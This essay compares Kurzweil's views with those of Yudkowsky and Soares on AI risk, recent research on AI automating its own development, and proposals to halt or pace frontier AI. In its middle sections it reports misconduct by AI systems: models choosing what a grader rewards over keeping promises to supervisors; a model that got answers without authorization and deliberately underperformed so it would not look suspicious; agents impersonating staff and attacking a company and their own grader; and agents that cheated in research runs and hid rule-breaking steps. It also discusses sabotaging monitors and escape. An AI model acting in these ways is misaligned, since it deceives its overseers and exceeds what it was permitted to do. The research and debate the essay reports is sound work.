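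Writing code is only part of research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on its own models' ratings, and people still supervised the work. In the same month, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

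These two estimates are consistent. If Claude did its 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the remaining 74 percent would take as long as before, so the whole would go 1/0.74 times as fast, a gain of 35 percent. Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the true gain may well be larger. But if AI only took over tasks, it would have to take over at least half of the work to double the pace.

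AI is also getting better at deciding what to do next. Anthropic compared Claude's judgment with its researchers' at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the researchers 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

AI systems do especially well when they can easily test many ideas and get a clear score. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that implements ideas from language models, runs the experiments and uses the results to guide its search. It found a method for the later stage of training that scored 69.4 percent, compared with 48.0 percent for a standard method. In another test, models tried to find faster ways to train a small image classifier. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Opus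 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly made small changes, such as shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75, while Anthropic's newer Claude Fable introduced new ideas.

Models do less well on ordinary research work. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

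Kurzweil can reasonably say that this looks more like his exponential curve than a hard takeoff. People still direct the research, and it needs vast amounts of hardware. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Readers who doubted that an AI could improve itself just by thinking in isolation have been right so far. But AI seems to be taking over AI research earlier than Kurzweil expected. That would weaken his plan for safety, because unless brain–computer interfaces also arrive early, people will have to live even longer alongside an AI they can't yet merge with.

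Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the early part of an intelligence explosion would look like this too. A rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is very fast, but it would also happen if AI quickly took over the easiest quarter of the work and then got stuck. Epoch AI's results make that possibility hard to dismiss. These results can't distinguish the two possibilities because they don't measure whether each improvement in AI leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, which is the condition Yudkowsky set in 2007.

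Even a proven intelligence explosion would only show how soon superintelligence might arrive, not what it would do, although it could make mistakes in training much more serious. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has warned that if AI systems develop their successors on their own, occasional faults in the models' goals could build up, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lost control.

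### Models that please the grader

The second prediction is that training gives AI systems goals nobody chose. This is hard to test because, as long as good behavior gets good scores, a model that does what its developers want behaves like one that does whatever scores well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work.

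They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In each pair, one copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other's said the reverse. They then ran about 300 trials on each copy, using coding tasks that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

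| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents about the grader made a large difference to the late version of the model, which often wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing what the grader rewards. They should have made little difference to a model that simply valued honesty.

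Højmark and colleagues could have just stated the grader's preferences in the prompt, but a capable model may not believe this or may realize it is being tested. GPT-5.5, for example, treated one such prompt as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted.

The researchers also tried preferences with no moral content, such as which kind of loop a program should use. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3 sided more with the grader as training went on. Its behavior changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. In a separate experiment on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, the ordinary model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

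This is good evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that training can produce goals its designers didn't want. If more training had made o3 less sensitive to the grader, that would have been evidence against them. It also shows the limits of Kurzweil's point about unreliable teachers. A network can average out a grader's random errors, but a model that optimizes for the grader's approval will exploit any error the grader makes consistently.

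But pleasing a grader is close to what the training rewarded, so it is not a very alien goal, and it is much easier to guess in advance than a taste for bright colors or smooth arm movements. Kurzweil can add that OpenAI had left out safety training, and that the late version kept its promises 91 percent of the time when it predicted that the grader would reward honesty, so developers may just need better graders.

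That might work as long as people can judge what an AI does. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model has no reason to follow its developers' wishes when no grader is present, and that it might eventually try to take control of the grading. More safety training might only teach it what graders look for. The experiment also can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. A superintelligence with either motive could behave very differently once people could no longer correct it.

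### Hidden cheating and overstepping

A model may also hide what it has done. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

The drop was associated with Astra's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks sound harmful out of context, such as teaching a model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for good results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

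OpenAI has made progress on a related fault. It tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it was allowed to work on. Without the safeguards used in the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time. The newer GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

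So OpenAI largely fixed the kind of behavior that Yudkowsky and Soares saw in o1, at least on this test. This fits both Kurzweil's belief that companies will correct faults their customers care about and MIRI's complaint that developers train away bad behavior without understanding where it comes from. Other agents still overstep. In October 2026, agents that the company Trajectory Labs was evaluating probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, though they didn't get any private data.

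OpenAI's test also involved a model that people could switch off at any time, so the result can't show whether a superintelligence would respect the same limits once nobody could enforce them.

### AI systems that repair other AI systems

The most hopeful recent result is in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten known failures in small open language models, such as Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3.5-2B. The failures included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

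For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The agents could see and build on one another's results, but they couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

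Chen and his co-authors measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of this number over three to five tests, which means multiplying the *n* results together and taking the *n*th root. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on two tests and does nothing on the third, the ordinary average is 53 percent, but the geometric mean is zero. This stopped an agent from succeeding by, for example, training a model to resist only one kind of disguised request. The researchers also rejected methods that made a model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

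The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety for ideas and received 30, covering seven of the ten failures. For all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

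The comparison favors the agents, because the human researchers had up to eight hours for an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' top method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead may be luck. But five agents, at about $4 an hour each, cost at most $960 for 48 hours, not counting the hardware for training, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

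Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much more capable system. They had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 using only about 2,400 examples. On the ten failures, the retrained model came close to the version that Anthropic released.

The agents were trying to fix misbehavior in other models, including a tendency to cheat for a better score, but some of them also cheated. The researchers found and excluded cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, or about 38. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck, some built training data to imitate the tests, and some hid a step that broke the rules.

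Kurzweil hopes that weaker AIs will help people align stronger ones. The main experiment only partly supports him, because a strong AI repaired much weaker models, whereas people trying to align a superintelligence would be weaker than the system they were aligning. Anthropic has studied a stand-in for that problem, in which small models supervise larger ones. The experiment with Sonnet 5 comes closer to what Kurzweil hopes for, but neither model was superintelligent.

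Yudkowsky and Soares can object that all ten failures were already known and had tests. They worry about a failure that would appear only once an AI could win a conflict with people, and nobody can safely test an AI under that condition. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much alignment research has no clear measure of success. AI agents could then produce convincing results with errors that both people and other agents miss, even if no AI is sabotaging the work. Developers would then be wrongly confident that the next system was safe.

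Still, Opus 4.8 did useful alignment research without being clever enough to solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that clever would be too dangerous to trust. Kraus thought there could be a period when AI is both useful and safe, and for faults that people can measure, that period seems to have begun.

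## Should AI development be halted?

Neither Kurzweil nor Yudkowsky signed the best-known call for a pause in AI development, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangerous technologies. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, which Kurzweil thought was too much to ask and Yudkowsky thought was far too little. When Business Insider reported on it, 1,125 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

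### Kurzweil's objections to a pause

Kurzweil (2023) explained that April, in *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, why he had not signed the letter. He called its criterion "too vague to be practical". The criticism was fair, because the letter told companies not to exceed GPT-4's power but didn't specify how to measure it. If a company had trained a small model that wrote better programs than GPT-4 but knew less history, nobody could have said whether the company had broken the pause.

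He also saw a "serious coordination problem", because those who paused might fall far behind companies or countries that didn't. Musk's behavior bore this out, as he signed the letter in March and announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

Kurzweil then listed fields that a pause would hold back, including medicine, education and renewable energy. He believed people could deal with the signers' worries "in a more tailored way", but the only detail he gave was a mention of the guidelines he had helped write at Asilomar in 2017. His 2024 book adds some detail by discussing alignment research, market pressure and better institutions.

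In the essay adapted from that book, Kurzweil writes of a "moral imperative" to realize the promise of new technologies while reducing the danger. For him, then, stopping would also harm people, so it isn't simply the cautious choice. He accepts that early regulation will contain mistakes, and thinks what matters most is how quickly policymakers learn from them. That approach is sensible for cars or medicines, but Yudkowsky and Soares think it fails for superintelligence, because the first serious mistake could kill everyone, including the policymakers who would need to learn from it.

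### Yudkowsky's worldwide halt

In his *Time* article *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected everyone who had signed the letter calling for it. He did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger.

Yudkowsky wanted governments to end large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for themselves or their armed forces. He wanted them to shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every AI chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train a model, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster anyway, they should be willing to bomb the cluster. He wrote that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs. Some readers took this as a call for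 nuclear strikes, and he replied that he had meant conventional ones.

Yudkowsky and Soares ask for much the same in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want to move all the chips that could train or run more powerful AI to places where inspectors from several countries can watch them. Since nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous, they suggest a low limit, with nobody allowed to keep more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without supervision. They would also ban publishing research into more efficient and powerful AI methods. If a country began to build an unmonitored data center, they say, other governments should tell it that they fear for their own lives and ask it to stop. If it refused, they think those governments should destroy the data center by sabotage, cyberattack or conventional airstrike, even if the country had nuclear weapons.

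### MIRI's draft agreement

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) is an early attempt to write a halt in legal language, and draws on principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Members of MIRI's staff later published a much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They define superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". They answer Kurzweil's complaint about vagueness by limiting something countable, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model.

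| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned |
| Training a new model with 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Needs approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| Training a new model with fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Free |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Banned |
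| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in monitored facilities |

These limits are low enough that the draft would have banned training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build AI for particular purposes, such as driving cars.

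The limit on clusters helps enforce the limit on training, because anyone who stayed below the first could break the second only very slowly. Sixteen H100s running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second and would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Real training rarely gets more than about half of a chip's full speed, which raises the time to four years. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit on clusters would affect few private individuals.

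The United States and China would run the agreement through a council that acts only when both countries agree. A technical body under the council would keep the list of approved methods and inspect data centers. The technical body's director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and their intelligence agencies.

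A country that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If a country seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If these failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. Under the draft, any unauthorized training above the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it is for. Members would also commit to a process for settling disputes, to avoid unnecessary attacks.

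Scher and colleagues expect that the halt could last for decades. Governments might end it once alignment researchers had years of success and largely agreed on which methods work. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that a halt would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and expose some secrets to inspectors. They also admit that the political will for it doesn't exist.

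### Can rivals agree to stop?

Scher and colleagues share Kurzweil's worry about rivals. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together but let everyone else continue, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. They conclude that a halt has to be worldwide and checked by inspectors. So Kurzweil's objection defeats the case for a voluntary pause like the one the 2023 letter proposed, but it is also the main reason for wanting a treaty.

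Whether governments would keep such a treaty depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is. Suppose a government believes that building one has a probability *p* of killing everyone. If it survives, it wins a prize worth *W*, and it counts extinction as a loss of *L*. While its rivals keep to the halt, secretly breaking it pays if

(1 − *p*) × *W* > *p* × *L*

If *p* is 90 percent, the prize has to be worth more than nine times the loss, and hardly any leader would think it is. At 10 percent, it only has to be worth more than a ninth of the loss, and a government that feared defeat in war might well think it is. Cheating is even more tempting if a rival is already doing it, because everyone faces the danger anyway and holding back gives up the prize.

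This weakens Scher and his co-authors' argument that even a 10 percent chance of extinction should persuade governments to accept the agreement. Such a risk may well persuade them to sign, but some would still be tempted to cheat, so the agreement would depend heavily on catching them. A halt would be far easier to maintain if leaders believed Yudkowsky and Soares's much higher estimate. Kurzweil expects military powers to race partly because he assumes that the winner would survive to enjoy the advantage.

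Kurzweil makes a similar point about autonomous weapons. In the essay from his book, he asks whether people would really want their own side to observe a ban if hostile forces ignored it. He thinks that if an enemy sent AI-controlled war machines, people would want even more intelligent machines to defend them. But a country can't defend itself with a superintelligence that it doesn't know how to control.

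Some people accept that a halt may become necessary but would rather wait. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) takes its subtitle from an argument for waiting: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Kokotajlo and Erdil both thought the world needed a plan either way. Patel adds that if superintelligence will require a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonizing China.

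Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because a halt would become harder to enforce, though waiting might also make voters and leaders more willing to stop. As long as no dangerous model exists, inspectors need to control only training. Once one exists, anybody with a copy and enough chips could run it, so inspectors would have to control everyday use of AI as well. They would also have more chips to find each year.

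### What nuclear weapons show

Kurzweil and MIRI both find hope in the history of nuclear weapons. Kurzweil thinks the absence of nuclear war shows that people can also use superintelligent AI responsibly. MIRI points to the agreements governments made to limit the weapons, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970 and has 191 members.

Kurzweil compares AI with nuclear weapons, but governments avoided nuclear war by deciding not to fire weapons they had already built. A superintelligence might act against its owners' wishes as soon as they switched it on, so if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, people would have to show restraint before they built it.

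The Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer to what MIRI wants, but its record would not be good enough for superintelligence. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built nuclear weapons. North Korea signed, withdrew and built them too. Scher and colleagues concede that a single superintelligence in a country outside the agreement could be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did a lot of good despite failing four times in half a century, but one failure of a treaty on superintelligence could kill everyone.

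Scher and his co-authors cite another precedent, the protocol against blinding laser weapons, because governments agreed on it before armies had used such weapons widely. But the protocol bans only their use and transfer, so a country could still build one in a laboratory. Armies also gave up little, because they had other ways to win battles. Superintelligence would be worth far more to any government that thought it could control it.

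AI chips are in some ways easier to monitor than nuclear material. Very few companies can make the best ones, and a frontier model needs thousands of them and a lot of electricity. But unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls by two thirds every year as researchers find better algorithms, so inspectors have to look for smaller and smaller clusters.

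Negotiations also take time. The START treaty on American and Soviet nuclear arms took nine years of on-and-off talks. If superintelligence is only a few years away, governments would have to move much faster. Scher and colleagues therefore also describe a staged version that starts with steps to build trust and make AI development more open.

### What delay would cost

Kurzweil objects that a pause would delay cures, which is a serious concern because about 62 million people die every year. If a superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, a one-year halt would allow 62 million people to die who could have been saved. But if it also had a 10 percent chance of killing the world's 8.3 billion people, building it would cause an expected 830 million deaths. A halt of less than 13 years that removed this danger would therefore prevent more deaths than it allowed.

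The answer changes a great deal with the size of the risk and with how many deaths a superintelligence could prevent:

| Chance of extinction that the halt removes | Longest worthwhile halt if superintelligence would prevent every death | If it would prevent a quarter of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (Bentham's Bulldog's estimate) | 3.5 years | 14 years |
| 10% | 13 years | 54 years |
| 50% | 67 years | 268 years |
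| 99% | 133 years | 530 years |

The calculation counts only people alive today and treats every death as equally bad. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a much longer halt, because extinction would prevent those generations from being born. The calculation also strongly favors Kurzweil's position by assuming that AI would end all deaths the moment it surpasses people, which even he doesn't expect.

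Still, it shows that his objection is a serious one. Many experts put the risk at around 10 percent, according to Scher and colleagues. If that is right and superintelligence would bring everything Kurzweil promises, a halt of several decades could lead to more deaths among people alive today than it prevented. Scher and his co-authors are more convincing when they say leaders should compare halts of different lengths. They think a halt of five years might reduce the risk substantially, but might not be enough.

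A halt would preserve some medical benefits. The draft agreement lets people keep using the models they already have and build specialized ones for tasks such as predicting how molecules behave. Doctors and chemists would still have years of work applying these. But they would have to do without the general models, more capable than today's, that Kurzweil counts on to cure aging.

### The danger of enforcement

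Bombing a data center in a country with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war. Yudkowsky accepts that danger because he thinks a superintelligence would kill everyone, whereas a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The reasoning is valid if extinction is nearly certain, but someone who puts the risk at 2.6 percent should be much less willing to bomb a data center.

Governments can also be wrong about what a site contains. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. A data center is even harder to judge from outside, because the same chips can train a frontier model or run an ordinary chatbot. Under the draft agreement, a country that refused to let inspectors in could be attacked over computers it was using for harmless work.

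The draft's defenders can reply that credible threats rarely have to be carried out, and that any serious law ultimately relies on force. That is fair, but the threat works only on a government that believes it. A government that thinks the danger from AI is imaginary may see the threat as a pretext for keeping its country weak.

Kurzweil argued in 2005 that a broad ban on a technology would require a totalitarian government. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the powers in their agreement, which include monitoring data centers and tracking researchers, but answer that the present course is more dangerous to freedom. They write that if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might hold more power than anyone in history. They also note that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities, controls exports and restricts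 the publication of some nuclear research.

A rule about clusters that cost half a million dollars is far from totalitarian. The ban on research is more troubling. Inspectors would have to interview scientists about their work and encourage their colleagues to report them. Scher and his co-authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which would limit the intrusion. But they themselves call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and defend it only because they think a halt would fail without it.

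### Better algorithms and the limits on computing

Scher and colleagues argue that each year developers need only a third as many operations as the year before to train a model of the same ability. A single discovery can also bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improved training efficiency 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. If research continued freely, home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models, and governments would have to monitor those computers too.

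Evidence from Anthropic has since made this problem look more urgent. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in AI's abilities. He reported that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that surpassed all earlier models. Public estimates of these numbers had usually been too high. He still considers computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

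Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a law covering only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would miss some very capable ones, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> for regulating large developers. McCandlish also expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger.

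The news alarmed some supporters of a treaty. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing. One such proposal, Plan A, would let everyone publish better algorithms because inspectors would watch every cluster big enough to exploit them. The plan is riskier if smaller clusters are enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had written only about "most" of the year's Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more computing. The effect on a treaty also depends on how much computing the truly dangerous abilities require, which nobody knows.

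MIRI's draft fares better than Plan A because its limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is a hundred times lower than Kaplan's figure. A developer would need about 23,000 H100s running at half speed to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days. Performing 10<sup>24</sup> in the same time would take only about 230, which are much easier to hide. If algorithms improve threefold a year, developers could close that hundredfold gap in a little over four years. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks", they would need about two and a half years.

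Kaplan's post therefore supports MIRI's claim that a limit on computing can't last without a ban on research. But it also makes the whole plan harder to accept, because that ban is the part that most resembles what Kurzweil feared in 2005.

The draft also has a timing problem. Scher and his co-authors meant it to take effect before AI could do much of the work of AI research. They warned that once such AI existed, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train it. By August 2026, Anthropic already estimated that Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably have to restrict some uses of existing models, which the 2025 draft was designed to avoid.

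### Measuring ability instead of computing

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested another kind of limit in November 2026. Companies would agree not to train a model whose *perplexity* was below a certain level until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and if it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Researchers more often use pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

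A limit on perplexity would cover gains from better algorithms as well as from extra computing. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, an organization that tests AI systems, who thought this made it much better than a limit on computing. But Kaplan notes that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore have very different abilities.

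Developers could also cheat the limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that didn't use the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary English badly, so its perplexity would look safe. They think the limit would do some good as one of several measures, though less than other proposals. So nobody has yet fully solved the problem Kurzweil identified in 2023 of saying exactly which systems a pause should cover.

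### Slowing down without stopping

Pachocki's proposal is an example of a newer idea that companies call *pacing*. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the growth of AI's abilities without halting it. Amodei is as hopeful about AI as Kurzweil in some respects. He thinks it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

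Amodei changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to break into the system that was grading them. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

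He wants outside evaluators to work inside each leading company with the same access as its employees, and he immediately committed Anthropic to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023. The models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so studying them to understand dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models are far more informative, and he thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. This partly vindicates Kurzweil's refusal to sign, though Kurzweil gave different reasons. But a halt in 2023 would have left fewer chips to find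 and weaker models to control, which matters more to anyone who doubts that a year or two of research would be enough.

His argument doesn't clearly favor pacing over a halt, either. Under MIRI's draft, researchers could keep studying existing models throughout the halt. Pacing would give them newer models to study, but it would also bring them closer to one they couldn't control. The choice depends on whether lessons from one model carry over to the next, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt, and on how much one values the benefits of continued progress.

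Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, researchers at the AI Futures Project, want a longer delay than Amodei. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), in July 2026 they proposed an international deal to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, "maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year. That would give governments time to deal with job losses and concentrated power as well as alignment.

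### Where the demand stands

Calls for a ban have gained many supporters since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. In October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely, and "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures. The statement sets no limit on computing power and doesn't specify who would enforce the ban, so people could sign it without accepting airstrikes or a ban on research.

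Other campaigners want to stop more than superintelligence. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal and founded the nonprofit Evitable, called for moratoriums on the growth of AI's computing power in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026). "We just don't know how to build it safely," he said.

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced models. They sued under California's laws against unfair business practices and cited warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity (Claims Journal, November 2026, "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development"). Even if the nonprofits won, the ruling would bind only those companies, and Chinese developers could carry on.

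Companies that try to slow down together also face legal trouble. In September, chatbot subscribers sued four AI companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors ("Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown," Associated Press, September 2026). Such legal trouble is one reason Amodei wants the government's help with coordination.

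No major proposal in the US Congress would halt AI development. Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. That might stop a dangerous product, but a superintelligence could escape during training or testing, before anyone asked for approval. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to what the campaigners want. It would let the government require limits on how fast AI's abilities grow and would put government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would not begin for 18 months.

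MIRI's plan needs the United States and China to lead, but President Donald Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that although AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026, "Trump warns against robust regulations").

Britain is more willing to negotiate. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced in "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI" (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents. It would not stop anyone from training a larger model, but MIRI's staged plan also begins with inspections and shared reports.

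Kurzweil's 2023 letter remains his clearest statement on whether to halt AI development. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quoted him in November on merging with AI and noted that he advises Subsense, a brain–computer interface company. He repeated his view that AI is an extension of people but didn't mention pausing or halting it, so his remarks don't show whether he has changed his mind since 2023.

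## How were the books received?

Reviewers generally found both books less convincing on politics than on technology. Kurzweil's critics thought he said very little about politics, and several of Yudkowsky and Soares's critics found their politics alarming. Some writers refused to side with either book because they see Kurzweil and Yudkowsky as believers in the same creed.

### The reviews of Kurzweil

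By 2024 Kurzweil's dates no longer seemed absurd. Honigmann (2024), in *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, a review for The Spectator, recalled that people had thought Kurzweil wildly over-optimistic twenty years earlier, and wrote that he now looked conservative beside much of Silicon Valley. The New Republic judged that many of his long-range claims about computing power had "landed on dimes". That is a little generous, because although computing kept getting exponentially cheaper, in 2023 it still cost about a hundred times as much as his formula implied.

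Honigmann called Kurzweil "a master of all sciences except politics". For example, Kurzweil mentions that people could print plastic guns that scanners can't detect, but his only answer is that governments will have to rethink their regulations. Kurzweil also thinks the fear that rich people will hoard the new abundance is a misunderstanding, and Honigmann asks whether Kurzweil has ever met any rich people. Honigmann's best point is that every technology in the book will probably create losers faster than it improves society as a whole, and political systems have not been getting exponentially better at helping losers.

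Reviewers with very different politics complained that Kurzweil trusts powerful people too much. The Cato Institute's reviewer shares his preference for letting people innovate without asking permission, but worries that this may be naive and thinks he overlooks how governments could use AI to spy on and censor their citizens. The New Republic has the same worry about companies. When Meta stopped work on a device that predicted, with 97 percent accuracy, the words people were thinking, Kurzweil expressed only disappointment. The podcaster Joe Rogan pressed him in March 2024 about the danger of a surveillance state, and Kurzweil replied with a remark about imperfections in how companies make phones.

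This is a bigger gap for Kurzweil than for most technology writers, because he wants people to connect their brains to remote computers. Whoever ran those computers might be able to read or change their customers' thoughts.

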